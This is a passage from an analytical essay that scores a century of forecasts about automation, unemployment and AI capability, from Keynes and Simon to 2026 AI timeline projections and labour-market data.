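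It is less clear why researchers' predicted dates for mathematics were so late, because the survey did not record their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they judged each task by the methods of 2016, which engineers had to adapt to one problem at a time. Large language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, then improved together at essays, translation, programming and eventually mathematics. Robots had no comparable data on how to fold a shirt. If this explanation is right, researchers who had watched language models improve should have made smaller errors afterwards. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on a recent panel expected AI to score 33 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

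## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 mostly expected too little of AI, which makes them unusual among the forecasters since 1930. The table lists the main cases. In the last column, "too much" means the forecaster expected a bigger or earlier change than happened, and "too little" means the forecaster expected a smaller or later one.

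| Forecast | Type | Horizon | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930: living standards rise four- to eightfold | Income | 100 years | Output per head up 5.8-fold in Britain and at least 7-fold in the US by 2024 | Right so far |
| Keynes, 1930: a fifteen-hour week | Employment (hours) | 100 years | 38.5 hours in the US in 2012 | Too much |
| Technocrats, 1932: half the unemployed stay jobless if output only recovers | Employment | Conditional | 5 to 7.7 million unemployed in 1937; forecast 6 to 7 million | Right |
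| Scott, 1933: 20 million unemployed | Employment | "Not long" | Peak of 12.8 million | Too much |
| Ogburn's group, 1937: thirteen inventions in wide use | Adoption | About 26 years | Eight were by 1963 | Right for eight, too much for five |
| Ogburn, 1937: the cotton picker displaces Southern workers | Displacement | No date | Machines picked nearly all the crop by 1970 | Right, though other causes acted first |
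| Wiener, 1949–50: unemployment worse than in the 1930s | Employment | 10–20 years | 3.5% in 1969 | Too much |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: four feats by computers | Capability | 10 years | None on time | Too much |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | Capability | 20 years | Not yet | Too much |
| Simon, 1960: people keep their jobs | Employment | 25 years | US employment rose from 66 to 107 million | Right |
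| Killingsworth, 1963: a tax cut leaves unemployment just below 5% | Employment | No date | 3.8% in 1966 | Too much |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1963: the same cut brings it to 4% | Employment | No date | 3.8% in 1966 | Right |
| Triple Revolution committee, 1964: private employers add few jobs | Employment | "Coming years" | Over 9 million added by 1969 | Too much |
| RAND panel, 1964: grammatical machine translation | Capability | 10–15 years | Late 2010s | Too much |
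| RAND panel, 1964: office automation displaces 25% of the workforce | Displacement | 10–15 years | Office and service employment grew | Too much |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1966: jobs in 1975 | Employment | About 10 years | Total 1.4% above the projection | Nearly right |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: computers cannot master driving in traffic | Capability | No date | Driverless taxis in 2020 | Too little |
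| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of US jobs at high risk | Exposure | "Perhaps a decade or two" | High-risk occupations grew 7.4% by 2018 | Impossible to score |
| Car and technology firms, 2013–17: seven promises | Capability and adoption | 1–7 years | None on time | Too much |
| Pew's pessimists, 2014: machines displace more jobs than they create | Employment | 11 years | US employment rose by 19 million | Probably too much |
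| World Economic Forum, 2016: 5.1 million fewer jobs | Employment | 5 years | Gains in Germany and Japan; the pandemic spoils the total | Too much for those two |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists | Capability | 5–10 years | True of some narrow tasks | Too much |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016: ten tasks | Capability | 4–43 years | Five sooner than forecast, two later | Mostly too little |

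### Total employment

Seven of these forecasts predicted high unemployment or net job losses across a whole economy, and six overstated the problem. The exception is the Technocrats' 1932 calculation, which was about right because they assumed output would only return to its 1929 level. Simon, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment to hold up and were right or nearly right.

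Predicting more jobs took little skill, because the population was growing. American employment has risen over every ten-year period since the late 1940s, even the one that ended in 2010, just after the financial crisis. Forecasts of a net loss could therefore fail even if machines destroyed many jobs.

The verdict also depends on how technological unemployment is defined. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, studied 133 articles from leading economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. Some writers apply the term to workers in a single occupation, and others only to a rise in the national unemployment rate. Telephone companies cut more than a quarter of their operators' jobs in the 1970s while total employment grew. That could count as technological unemployment for a writer who looks at one occupation, but not for Keynes,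 who was concerned with the whole economy.

### What machines could do

Capability forecasts made in the 1950s and 1960s were mostly too early, by 30 years for chess and about 40 for translation. Those made in 2016 were more often too late. Both periods have exceptions. The RAND panel was right about computers that look up legal information, and researchers in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry sooner than the robots were able to.

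Whether forecasts were too early or too late depended more on the kind of task than on the decade. Forecasters have nearly always expected physical work to be easier for machines than it was, from the RAND panel's household robots to laundry and driverless cars. The main exception is Levy and Murnane, who expected driving to be harder to automate than it was. Forecasts about language and reasoning were far too early in the 1960s but too late in 2016, especially for mathematics. Researchers may have become cautious because they knew how earlier promises had failed, but the 2016 survey had no question about this.

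### Particular occupations

Some of the best forecasts concerned particular kinds of work. Ogburn was right to worry about cotton pickers, and Frey and Osborne put telemarketers at the top of their ranking, where half the jobs later disappeared. Such ratings have also had some success in Germany. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites research that found slower job growth in occupations that the federal employment agency's research institute rates as more automatable.

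The numbers of radiologists, truck drivers and fast-food workers all grew after well-known warnings about their jobs. Official projections were also much less accurate for occupations than for the whole economy. The Bureau's projection of total employment in 1975 was off by 1.4 percent, while its average error for individual occupations was 20.8 percent. Errors for different occupations partly cancel out in the total, and people who leave a shrinking occupation usually find work in another.

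Forecasts about occupations therefore did better only in that some of the predicted declines happened, whereas no forecast of lasting mass unemployment has come true.

### Unemployment and alarm

Mokyr and colleagues observe that people worry about machines when growth is slow, which fits the 1930s best. They quote Ewan Clague, a labour economist who wrote in 1935 that machines would keep displacing workers faster than employers could reabsorb them. Unemployment that year was 20.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*. The pattern also fits the late-1950s slump, which *The Nation* called the "Automation Depression", and 1961, when *Time* published "The Automation Jobless". Pessimists Archive records both phrases.

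The mid-1960s fit less well. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" in those years, but unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 5.2 percent in 1964 and 3.8 percent in 1966, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024). The Triple Revolution committee wrote to Johnson three years into the recovery.

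The alarm of the 2010s began when unemployment was high but did not fade as the rate fell from 7.4 percent in 2013 to 4.4 percent in 2017. Hinton made his remark about radiologists in 2016, and the gloomiest estimates for truck drivers date from 2017. In *False Alarmism*, published in May 2017, Atkinson and Wu complained that it had become "an article of faith" that the labour market was undergoing almost unprecedented disruption.

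Actual disruption does not explain the alarm either. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) measures disruption by the share of employment that moves between industries or occupations, and reports that this share was at times more than twice as high in the mid-twentieth century as it is today. The worry in 2016 and 2017 seems more likely to have come from public demonstrations of self-driving cars and image recognition than from the state of the labour market.

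Recessions have made people more afraid of machines, but other evidence suggests that people can become alarmed in good times too. Prospect's review of Robert Shiller's *Narrative Economics* reports that newspaper mentions of automation or AI jumped in the 1960s, 1980s, 1990s and 2010s, and American unemployment fell for most of the 1990s. This is weak evidence, because mentions can reflect excitement as well as fear. The Economist cites a more direct measure, a survey in which the average American now sees a 22 percent chance of losing their job within five years. That is higher than during the financial crisis, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts unemployment in 2025 at only 4.3 percent.

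### Recurring errors

Many forecasters treated a job as if it were one task, as Hinton did with radiologists. In the 1960s, President Johnson's secretary of labor, Willard Wirtz, said the new machines had skills equivalent to a high school diploma, according to Portside. A computer of that time could add up a payroll faster than any high school graduate, but it could not deal with an angry customer or restock a shelf.

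Others left out demand. The Technocrats counted the hours it took to make a car without asking how many more cars people would buy. Forecasters also find it hard to allow for products that do not exist yet. Mokyr and colleagues write that economists of the Industrial Revolution essentially missed the industries that new products would create. This makes forecasts too gloomy, because forecasters can list the jobs that a machine threatens but not the ones that have yet to be invented.

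Forecasters who saw a working machine often assumed that employers would soon use it everywhere. James Watt greatly improved the steam engine between the 1760s and the 1780s, but The Economist notes that the steam engines at work in Britain in 1830 totaled about 160,000 horsepower, roughly as much as 1,000 cars today. Some jobs survive even when the technology is ready. *More than programming?* (2023) points out that machines could already do most of an airline pilot's work, and airlines still employ pilots.

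Forecasters can also mistake a recession for a trend. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, Seligman cited an official estimate that technology had removed more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, and he expected worse to come. But 1953 was a boom year and 1959 followed a recession. Manufacturing employment reached 17.3 million in 1964 and 20.2 million in 1973.

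However, the effects of recessions and technology on jobs are hard to separate. The Economist reports that almost all the routine jobs that have disappeared in America did so during downturns, when companies had to make radical changes to survive. Automation may therefore determine which jobs never come back after a recession, even if weak demand explains the high unemployment during it.

People who played down the danger made different mistakes. In 1848 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that better methods of production seldom if ever harmed the working classes "in the aggregate", even temporarily. Looking at the working classes as a whole misses the harm to groups like the handloom weavers. A century later, economists took reassurance from national figures that obscured the coal towns of Appalachia and the men who slowly dropped out of the labour force.

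Reassuring forecasts also covered the number of new jobs but not their quality. The sociologist Ida Hoos spent three years studying 19 firms that had installed computers. As Portside recounts, Hoos reported in 1960 that the new key-punch operators, who typed data onto cards, felt "chained to the machine" in jobs with no prospect of promotion.

Historians still disagree about how much harm the reassuring writers overlooked. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that British wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. The Economist replies that wages had grown no faster in the half-century before, and attributes expensive food to war and grain tariffs. This is a good reason not to blame machines for all the period's hardship, but average wages cannot show what happened to the weavers.

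### Whether expertise or method helped

Expertise gave forecasters no reliable advantage. Wise found none for predictions made between 1890 and 1940, and the economists of the 1930s contradicted one another. Clague, who later ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics for almost twenty years, expected displacement to continue. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines". Lonigan was closer to the truth, but nobody could have known that from their credentials.

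Expertise may help forecasters with some questions and not others. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

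More elaborate statistics have not settled much either. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) found that estimates of automation risk differ mainly because researchers designed their models differently, not because tasks vary within occupations. This supports Coelli and Borland's explanation of the gap between the 47 and 9 percent estimates.

Mullins (2018) compared forecasting methods directly in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study Muehlhauser commissioned from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. The firm's analysts collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered subjects from population to spaceflight, and all were made for at least ten years ahead. The analysts could check 435 of them and dropped 12 of those for extreme errors, which left 423.

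A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within it. By this standard 36 percent of the forecasts succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

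| Method | Forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 78 | 38 | 49% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 41 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 10 | 17% |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | – | 21% |

Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, but expert opinion did worse than the calculated guess. The statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance.

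The figure for guessing is doubtful. Mullins assumed that a guesser picks a horizon of 1 to 36 years at random, and that the event happens at a random time within 59 years. The average horizon is then 18.5 years, which gives a window of 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 18.5, or about 12 years, and a success rate of 12 out of 59, or roughly 21 percent. But only 236 of the 423 events had happened by the time of the study. If a guesser's events were as likely as the experts' not to have happened, the success rate for guessing would be about 12 percent, and the experts would have done better than that. Muehlhauser also finds the benchmark unconvincing.

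The comparison of methods depends on a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts that the analysts checked came from the 1964 RAND report. Half of the successful forecasts from numerical trends came from one NASA report, which covered a field where NASA ran the American programme. The study therefore cannot show whether trends are a better method or whether those documents covered easier subjects.

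About 34 percent of forecasts succeeded at ten years, 34 percent at 11 to 20 years and 37 percent beyond that, and Mullins concludes that no horizon was more accurate than another. These similar rates are less surprising given that the time allowed for success grows with the horizon, from 7 years for a ten-year forecast to 19 years for a thirty-year one. By the study's formula, a guess would succeed 12 percent of the time at ten years and 32 percent at thirty, so ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while the longest did only slightly better.

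Mullins also reports that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late, but this covers only events that happened. Among the expert forecasts, 19 events had happened, on average six years sooner than predicted, and the other 39 had not. Vague wording also caused problems. The RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The analysts matched this to the bazooka of 1942, so it became one of the 12 forecasts they dropped. None of the 423 forecasts said that something would not happen by a certain date, so the study cannot be used to judge sceptics such as Levy and Murnane.

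### Small numbers and famous forecasts

The comparative table has 23 rows but far fewer independent tests. The six forecasts that overstated unemployment or job losses come from only three periods, mostly in the United States. Wiener, Killingsworth and the Triple Revolution committee were all wrong about the same 1960s boom, so their failures are close to a single piece of evidence.

If one alarm in three is justified and the alarms are independent, three alarms would all prove false about 30 percent of the time, and six would do so about 9 percent of the time. Counting the waves of the 1980s and 1990s as two more false alarms would bring the total from three to five, and five would all prove false about 13 percent of the time. Three false alarms are therefore compatible with a substantial risk that the next alarm will be justified, even before considering whether the machines are different.

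The choice of forecasts also biases the count. Hinton's and Simon's predictions are in the table because people remember them, and people remember them partly because they failed. Forecasters who published whole lists, such as Ogburn's group and the Bureau, often did better, though lists may contain easier predictions. Kahn and Wiener also published a list, but Mullins counted only 12 successes among the 32 forecasts that the analysts checked from their book.

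The same bias applies to sceptics, because people rarely quote the ones who were right. The table therefore probably exaggerates the errors of both alarmists and sceptics, but nobody can say by how much without a full list of what people predicted.

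## What the record implies for present claims about transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and some forecasters expect it within a few years. Sceptics answer that experts have raised similar alarms since the 1930s and that mass unemployment never followed. The usual reply is that AI differs from earlier machines because it could also do the new jobs that automation creates.

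### The argument from past false alarms

The sceptics' argument runs as follows:

1. Experts have repeatedly warned that machines would soon cause lasting mass unemployment.
2. Those warnings were false.
3. Present warnings about AI belong to the same reference class, the set of past cases that one compares with a new one.
4. A new case usually turns out like the others in its class.
5. So the present warnings are probably false.

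The Bureau of Labor Statistics relies on a version of this argument in its employment projections. It assumes that technology will keep changing the economy at its past pace because displacement "tends to take longer than technologists typically expect" (*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, 2025).

The warnings were frequent, but they came in only three waves, or five counting the milder worries of the 1980s and 1990s. They were wrong only about mass unemployment. Machines took the work of cotton pickers and telephone operators, and a computer became chess champion, though thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. The argument from past false alarms therefore applies to forecasts of unemployment, but has little force against forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

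The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that roughly indicates how much a run of false alarms should reassure people. If one starts with no idea how often such alarms come true, and the first n are all false, the chance that the next is true is 1/(n + 2), which is 20 percent after three false alarms and about 14 percent after five. By this rule, the present warnings are probably false, as the sceptics conclude, but a one-in-five chance of mass unemployment would still be a serious danger.

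If machines that can do all human work ever arrive, every earlier alarm about them will have been false. People would therefore see an unbroken run of false alarms shortly before the machines arrived, just as they would if the machines were never going to arrive.

The most doubtful step is the choice of reference class, because different classes point in different directions.

| Reference class | Record | What it suggests about present forecasts |
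|---|---|---|
| Warnings of lasting mass unemployment since 1930 | None came true | Too alarming |
| Computer scientists' capability forecasts, 1957–1965 | Mostly decades too early | Too early |
| AI researchers' forecasts for ten tasks, 2016 | Five too late, two too early | Somewhat too late |
| Changes as large as the Industrial Revolution | Two in about 10,000 years, counting the start of farming | Very unlikely in any one decade |

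The last class gives a chance of about 0.2 percent per decade, which is far too low to take seriously now that companies are building machines that can write software and prove theorems. A reference class is useful if its members share the cause of the outcome. The earlier alarms were wrong because machines took over only some tasks, demand grew, and new kinds of work appeared. Present warnings belong in the same class if AI leaves those three conditions in place.

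Laplace's figure is only a starting point. Someone who starts at 20 percent and then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false should move to 50 percent. But such evidence is easy to overrate. Michael and the Triple Revolution committee also believed that their machines were unlike all earlier ones. All the false alarms involved a feeling that the technology was new, so that feeling can't distinguish a true alarm from a false one.

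### The argument that AI could do the new jobs too

New kinds of work have been very important. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60 percent of Americans in 2018 worked in jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. The argument that AI differs starts from the same history as the sceptics':

1. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, including new ones.
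2. Displaced workers found jobs largely because of those remaining and new tasks.
3. AI, together with robots, will be able to do new tasks as well as old ones, more cheaply than people and almost as soon as the tasks appear.
4. So employers will have little reason to hire people for either.

The best-known advocate of the view that AI is a general substitute for human labor is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his January 2026 essay, which called AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

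History supports the first two steps, so the dispute is about whether AI will be able to do new tasks too. AI can't yet do all of the old ones. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no occupation in the O\*NET database in which people use the company's AI, Claude, for every task. But language models improved at many kinds of work at the same time, which no earlier machine did. Nobody has measured whether AI would learn a wholly new occupation faster than people.

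Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) adds that AI will spread faster and through more industries than earlier technologies. Esposito and Zhang report that 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for work by the second quarter of 2026. Counting from the release of the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, they find that AI took about as long as the internet to reach this level, while the personal computer took sixteen years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI took three and a half years, much less than either. The claim that AI spreads faster is therefore right for the personal computer, but whether it is right for the internet depends on the starting date.

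The 1966 fable about horses shows how machines can displace a whole group of workers. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and trucks replaced horses, which could not learn any work that the machines couldn't do. People can, but this helps them only if they learn a new job before AI does. People also own property, buy things and vote, which could protect their incomes even if it didn't protect their jobs.

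One reply is comparative advantage, which in Simon's version keeps people employed as long as machine time is scarce. In Esposito and Zhang's model, it also matters whether people still need to check AI's work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, at a wage of $40. With AI it takes $10 of computing and a quarter of an hour of a person's time to check the result, which costs another $10. The employer saves $20 and switches to AI. Even if computing became free, the task would still take a quarter of an hour of a person's time. But if AI needed no checking, the price of computing would limit what anyone could earn from the task. If that price halved every year, a limit of $30 an hour would fall below $1 in five years.

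Another reply is that customers will keep paying for some services, such as nursing, teaching or live music, because a person provides them. Suppose wages are 60 percent of national income today, and machines later do everything except these services, on which people spend 30 percent of their income. The share going to wages then halves. If national income has grown tenfold, total wages are five times as high as before, but if it has grown by only half, they are a quarter lower. This reply is therefore strongest if AI makes the economy much richer. Nobody knows how much people would spend on human services once machines offered good substitutes.

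Amodei himself offered a third reply in May 2026. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10% of the job" and becomes about ten times as productive. Whether the workers keep their jobs then depends on demand, which the Technocrats ignored. If customers buy only twice as much, four-fifths of the jobs disappear. The reply also fails once AI can do the last 10 percent. A month later Amodei again warned of lasting job losses, which he thought might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

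The historical record cannot refute the argument that AI differs from earlier machines, because none of those machines could do both old jobs and new ones. But the argument provides no date for transformative AI, so someone could accept all of it and still think that 2030 is much too early.

### How forecasts made since 2025 have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

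| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI can do four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
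| Important unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

On both tests, Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the other forecasters, so their errors were even larger than his. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. These results are less independent than they look, because a single burst of progress made many forecasts wrong at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and some of them were his own.

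The loudest public predictions about AI give a different impression. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects these predictions and had settled five of them by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the claims that in 2025 AI would write 90 percent of code and become smarter than any human. Five is a small sample, and the loudest predictions tend to be extreme. But these results are compatible with Todd's, since the loudest forecasters were often company leaders, the one group Todd found too optimistic.

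The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and many readers thought it absurdly fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and by July they had raised this to about 75 percent. At that pace, a change the scenario expected in a year takes sixteen months. By comparison, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty, which is a pace of 25 percent.

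These results provide very little evidence about jobs, because most of them measure what AI can do and a few measure how much people use it. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on employment or national output by now, and that they were right. Knowing the test scores in advance would probably have made their employment forecasts worse, as with Pew's respondents in 2014. However, many of the highest scores are only months old, so employers have had hardly any time to act on them.

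### The labour market by December 2026

US payrolls shrank by a negligible 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number in work hardly changed.

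This could mean that employers did not want more workers or that they could not find them. One economist whom Rainey quotes takes the second view and calls the report "awesomely strong". Pay suggests otherwise, because hourly wages rose by 3 percent while prices rose by 3.7 percent, and employers who are short of workers usually have to offer more. Only 328,000 people had stopped looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them, so few seem to have given up, whether because of AI or anything else. The totals rule out a sudden loss of many millions of jobs, but they cannot separate a smaller effect of AI from the effects of retirement, immigration and interest rates.

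McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. This is better evidence than the national total, because a recession or a change in immigration would affect both groups. But the official survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison misses graduates who have never had one.

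Other evidence suggests that the effect is concentrated among young people. Esposito and Zhang summarise a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. By August 2026 the data firm Revelio Labs put the gap at 20 percent for the youngest workers and 7 percent for workers of all ages. McCrory also reports weaker hiring of young people.

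A relative fall of 16 percent need not involve any job losses, since it would also appear if the number of these workers stayed the same while comparable employment grew by 19 percent. The fall is concentrated in automated work, as one would expect if AI were the cause, but software companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Using official Danish records, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had changed earnings and hours by no more than 2 percent two years after people adopted it. Both sets of findings could be right if AI has a large effect on new workers and a tiny one on established workers.

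Such comparisons are only as reliable as the exposure scores they use. Researchers now often ask a language model which tasks AI could speed up. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that changing how much randomness the model uses altered its answer for more than 20 percent of 18,796 tasks. When they gave the model news reports and research summaries, the share fell below 1.6 percent. Scores made without such evidence were often far higher than people's actual use of AI. A study that misclassifies occupations' exposure will tend to find no effect even where there is one.

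Companies blamed AI for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to the Miami Herald, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and estimates that data centre construction has meanwhile added 319,000 jobs. Private employers cut about 7 million jobs in an ordinary quarter, so layoffs blamed on AI are a very small share of all job cuts.

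The count could be wrong in either direction. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it efficient, and a company that stops replacing people who leave will not announce any layoffs. Axios expected employers to begin this way, by not opening or filling jobs. Weak hiring of young workers fits that account better than the layoff figures do.

AI is most advanced in programming, so programming gives the earliest view of how saved labour becomes a finished product. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a report in Ars Technica that human review had "absorbed" the gains from AI coding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers did propose twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But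 MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent.

A 30 percent rise in releases is consistent with AI having removed a little under a quarter of the work in each one. The remaining work includes deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. These studies separate capability from output better than any employment figure can, and they help explain why such capable machines have displaced so few people. This limit on output may not last, because AI may learn to do the reviewing as well. Downloads did not keep up with the extra code, so some of the new software may have lacked users.

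### Why losses may appear before new jobs

Flat employment could also hide a change that official statistics are slow to record. Esposito and Zhang argue that existing firms can immediately use AI to save labour, whereas new firms must first develop a product and find customers. Both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI models.

Their historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added 2.78 million jobs a year on average, while existing firms lost almost a million. But new firms would show gains in any period, because a firm has no jobs to cut in the year it opens, so a comparison of industries is more relevant. By 1982, existing firms had lost noticeably more jobs in the industries most exposed to automation. New firms in those industries seemed to make up much of the loss by 1998, but the estimates are too imprecise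 to be sure.

The paper then models a 50 percent improvement in how efficiently AI uses computing power, together with a reduction in the effort needed to start a project. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, they fall by at most 0.23 percent and recover in just under seven. In an economy with 160 million payroll jobs, the first drop in hours is equivalent to about 7 million jobs and the second to fewer than 400,000.

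Data up to the first quarter of 2026 rule out a sudden fall in jobs. Industries more exposed to language models had neither lost significantly more jobs at existing workplaces nor gained more at new ones. But Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that a gradual effect and no effect would look the same in these figures. Other studies they cite find 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI helps people start a business, though the new firms are small and may not hire many people.

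The model cannot settle whether AI differs from earlier machines, because it includes only a limited improvement and always requires people to check some of the work. But it shows that an early fall in employment would be poor evidence of a permanent one. Likewise, stable employment in 2026 is poor evidence about employment in 2030.

### Three present claims

The table applies the scoring rules to three current forecasts.

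| | Amodei, May 2025 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% | 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | US employment grows by 3.5%, from 170.3 to 176.2 million |
| Type | Displacement and employment | Capability | Employment |
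| Horizon | 1–5 years, so by May 2030 | About 14 months, to the end of 2027 | 10 years, to 2035 |
| Main steps | AI does the work alone; employers adopt it quickly; displaced workers find nothing else | AI keeps speeding up AI research; nobody deliberately slows it | Technology changes work at its past pace; full employment in 2035 |
| Closest past case | Wiener, 1949–50 | Simon and Newell, 1957 | The Bureau's projections for 1975 |
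| Verdict so far | Not yet due; no sign of the unemployment | Not yet due | Not yet due |

**Entry-level office jobs.** Amodei said that AI "could" do this, so strictly read, no outcome would prove him wrong. If "could" is read as "probably will", which may be more than he meant, the figures and deadline are clear enough to score. In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed, or 4.0 percent of the labour force. A rate of 10 percent would mean about 10 million more, and 20 percent about 27 million more. For half of the entry-level office jobs to account for all 27 million, there would have to be 54 million such jobs, or about a third of all jobs in the country. Unemployment of 20 percent would therefore require job losses to spread well beyond the group that Amodei named, perhaps because people without wages spend less, as the Triple Revolution committee argued.

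The fall in young people's employment is in the direction Amodei expected, but far short of half. Like Wiener, whose forecast was much too high, Amodei helped build the technology and warned the public about it. His own economist, McCrory, did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, reports that Anthropic has since described three possible levels of disruption. These cannot be scored together as one forecast unless each has a probability.

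In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

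The group's dates have moved a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecast, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), hardly changed. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's figures three months later. That surprise is a good reason to expect AI sooner and a reason to trust the group's model less. The new forecast uses several methods, but most of them extend the same recent trend.

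If progress again runs at 75 percent of the expected pace, a forecast date of the end of 2027 becomes mid-2028. At 25 percent, the pace for Simon and Newell's chess forecast, it becomes mid-2031. Even that error would add less than four years, because the forecast date is so close. The chess forecast may be too generous a comparison, since Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work has still not come true after more than sixty years.

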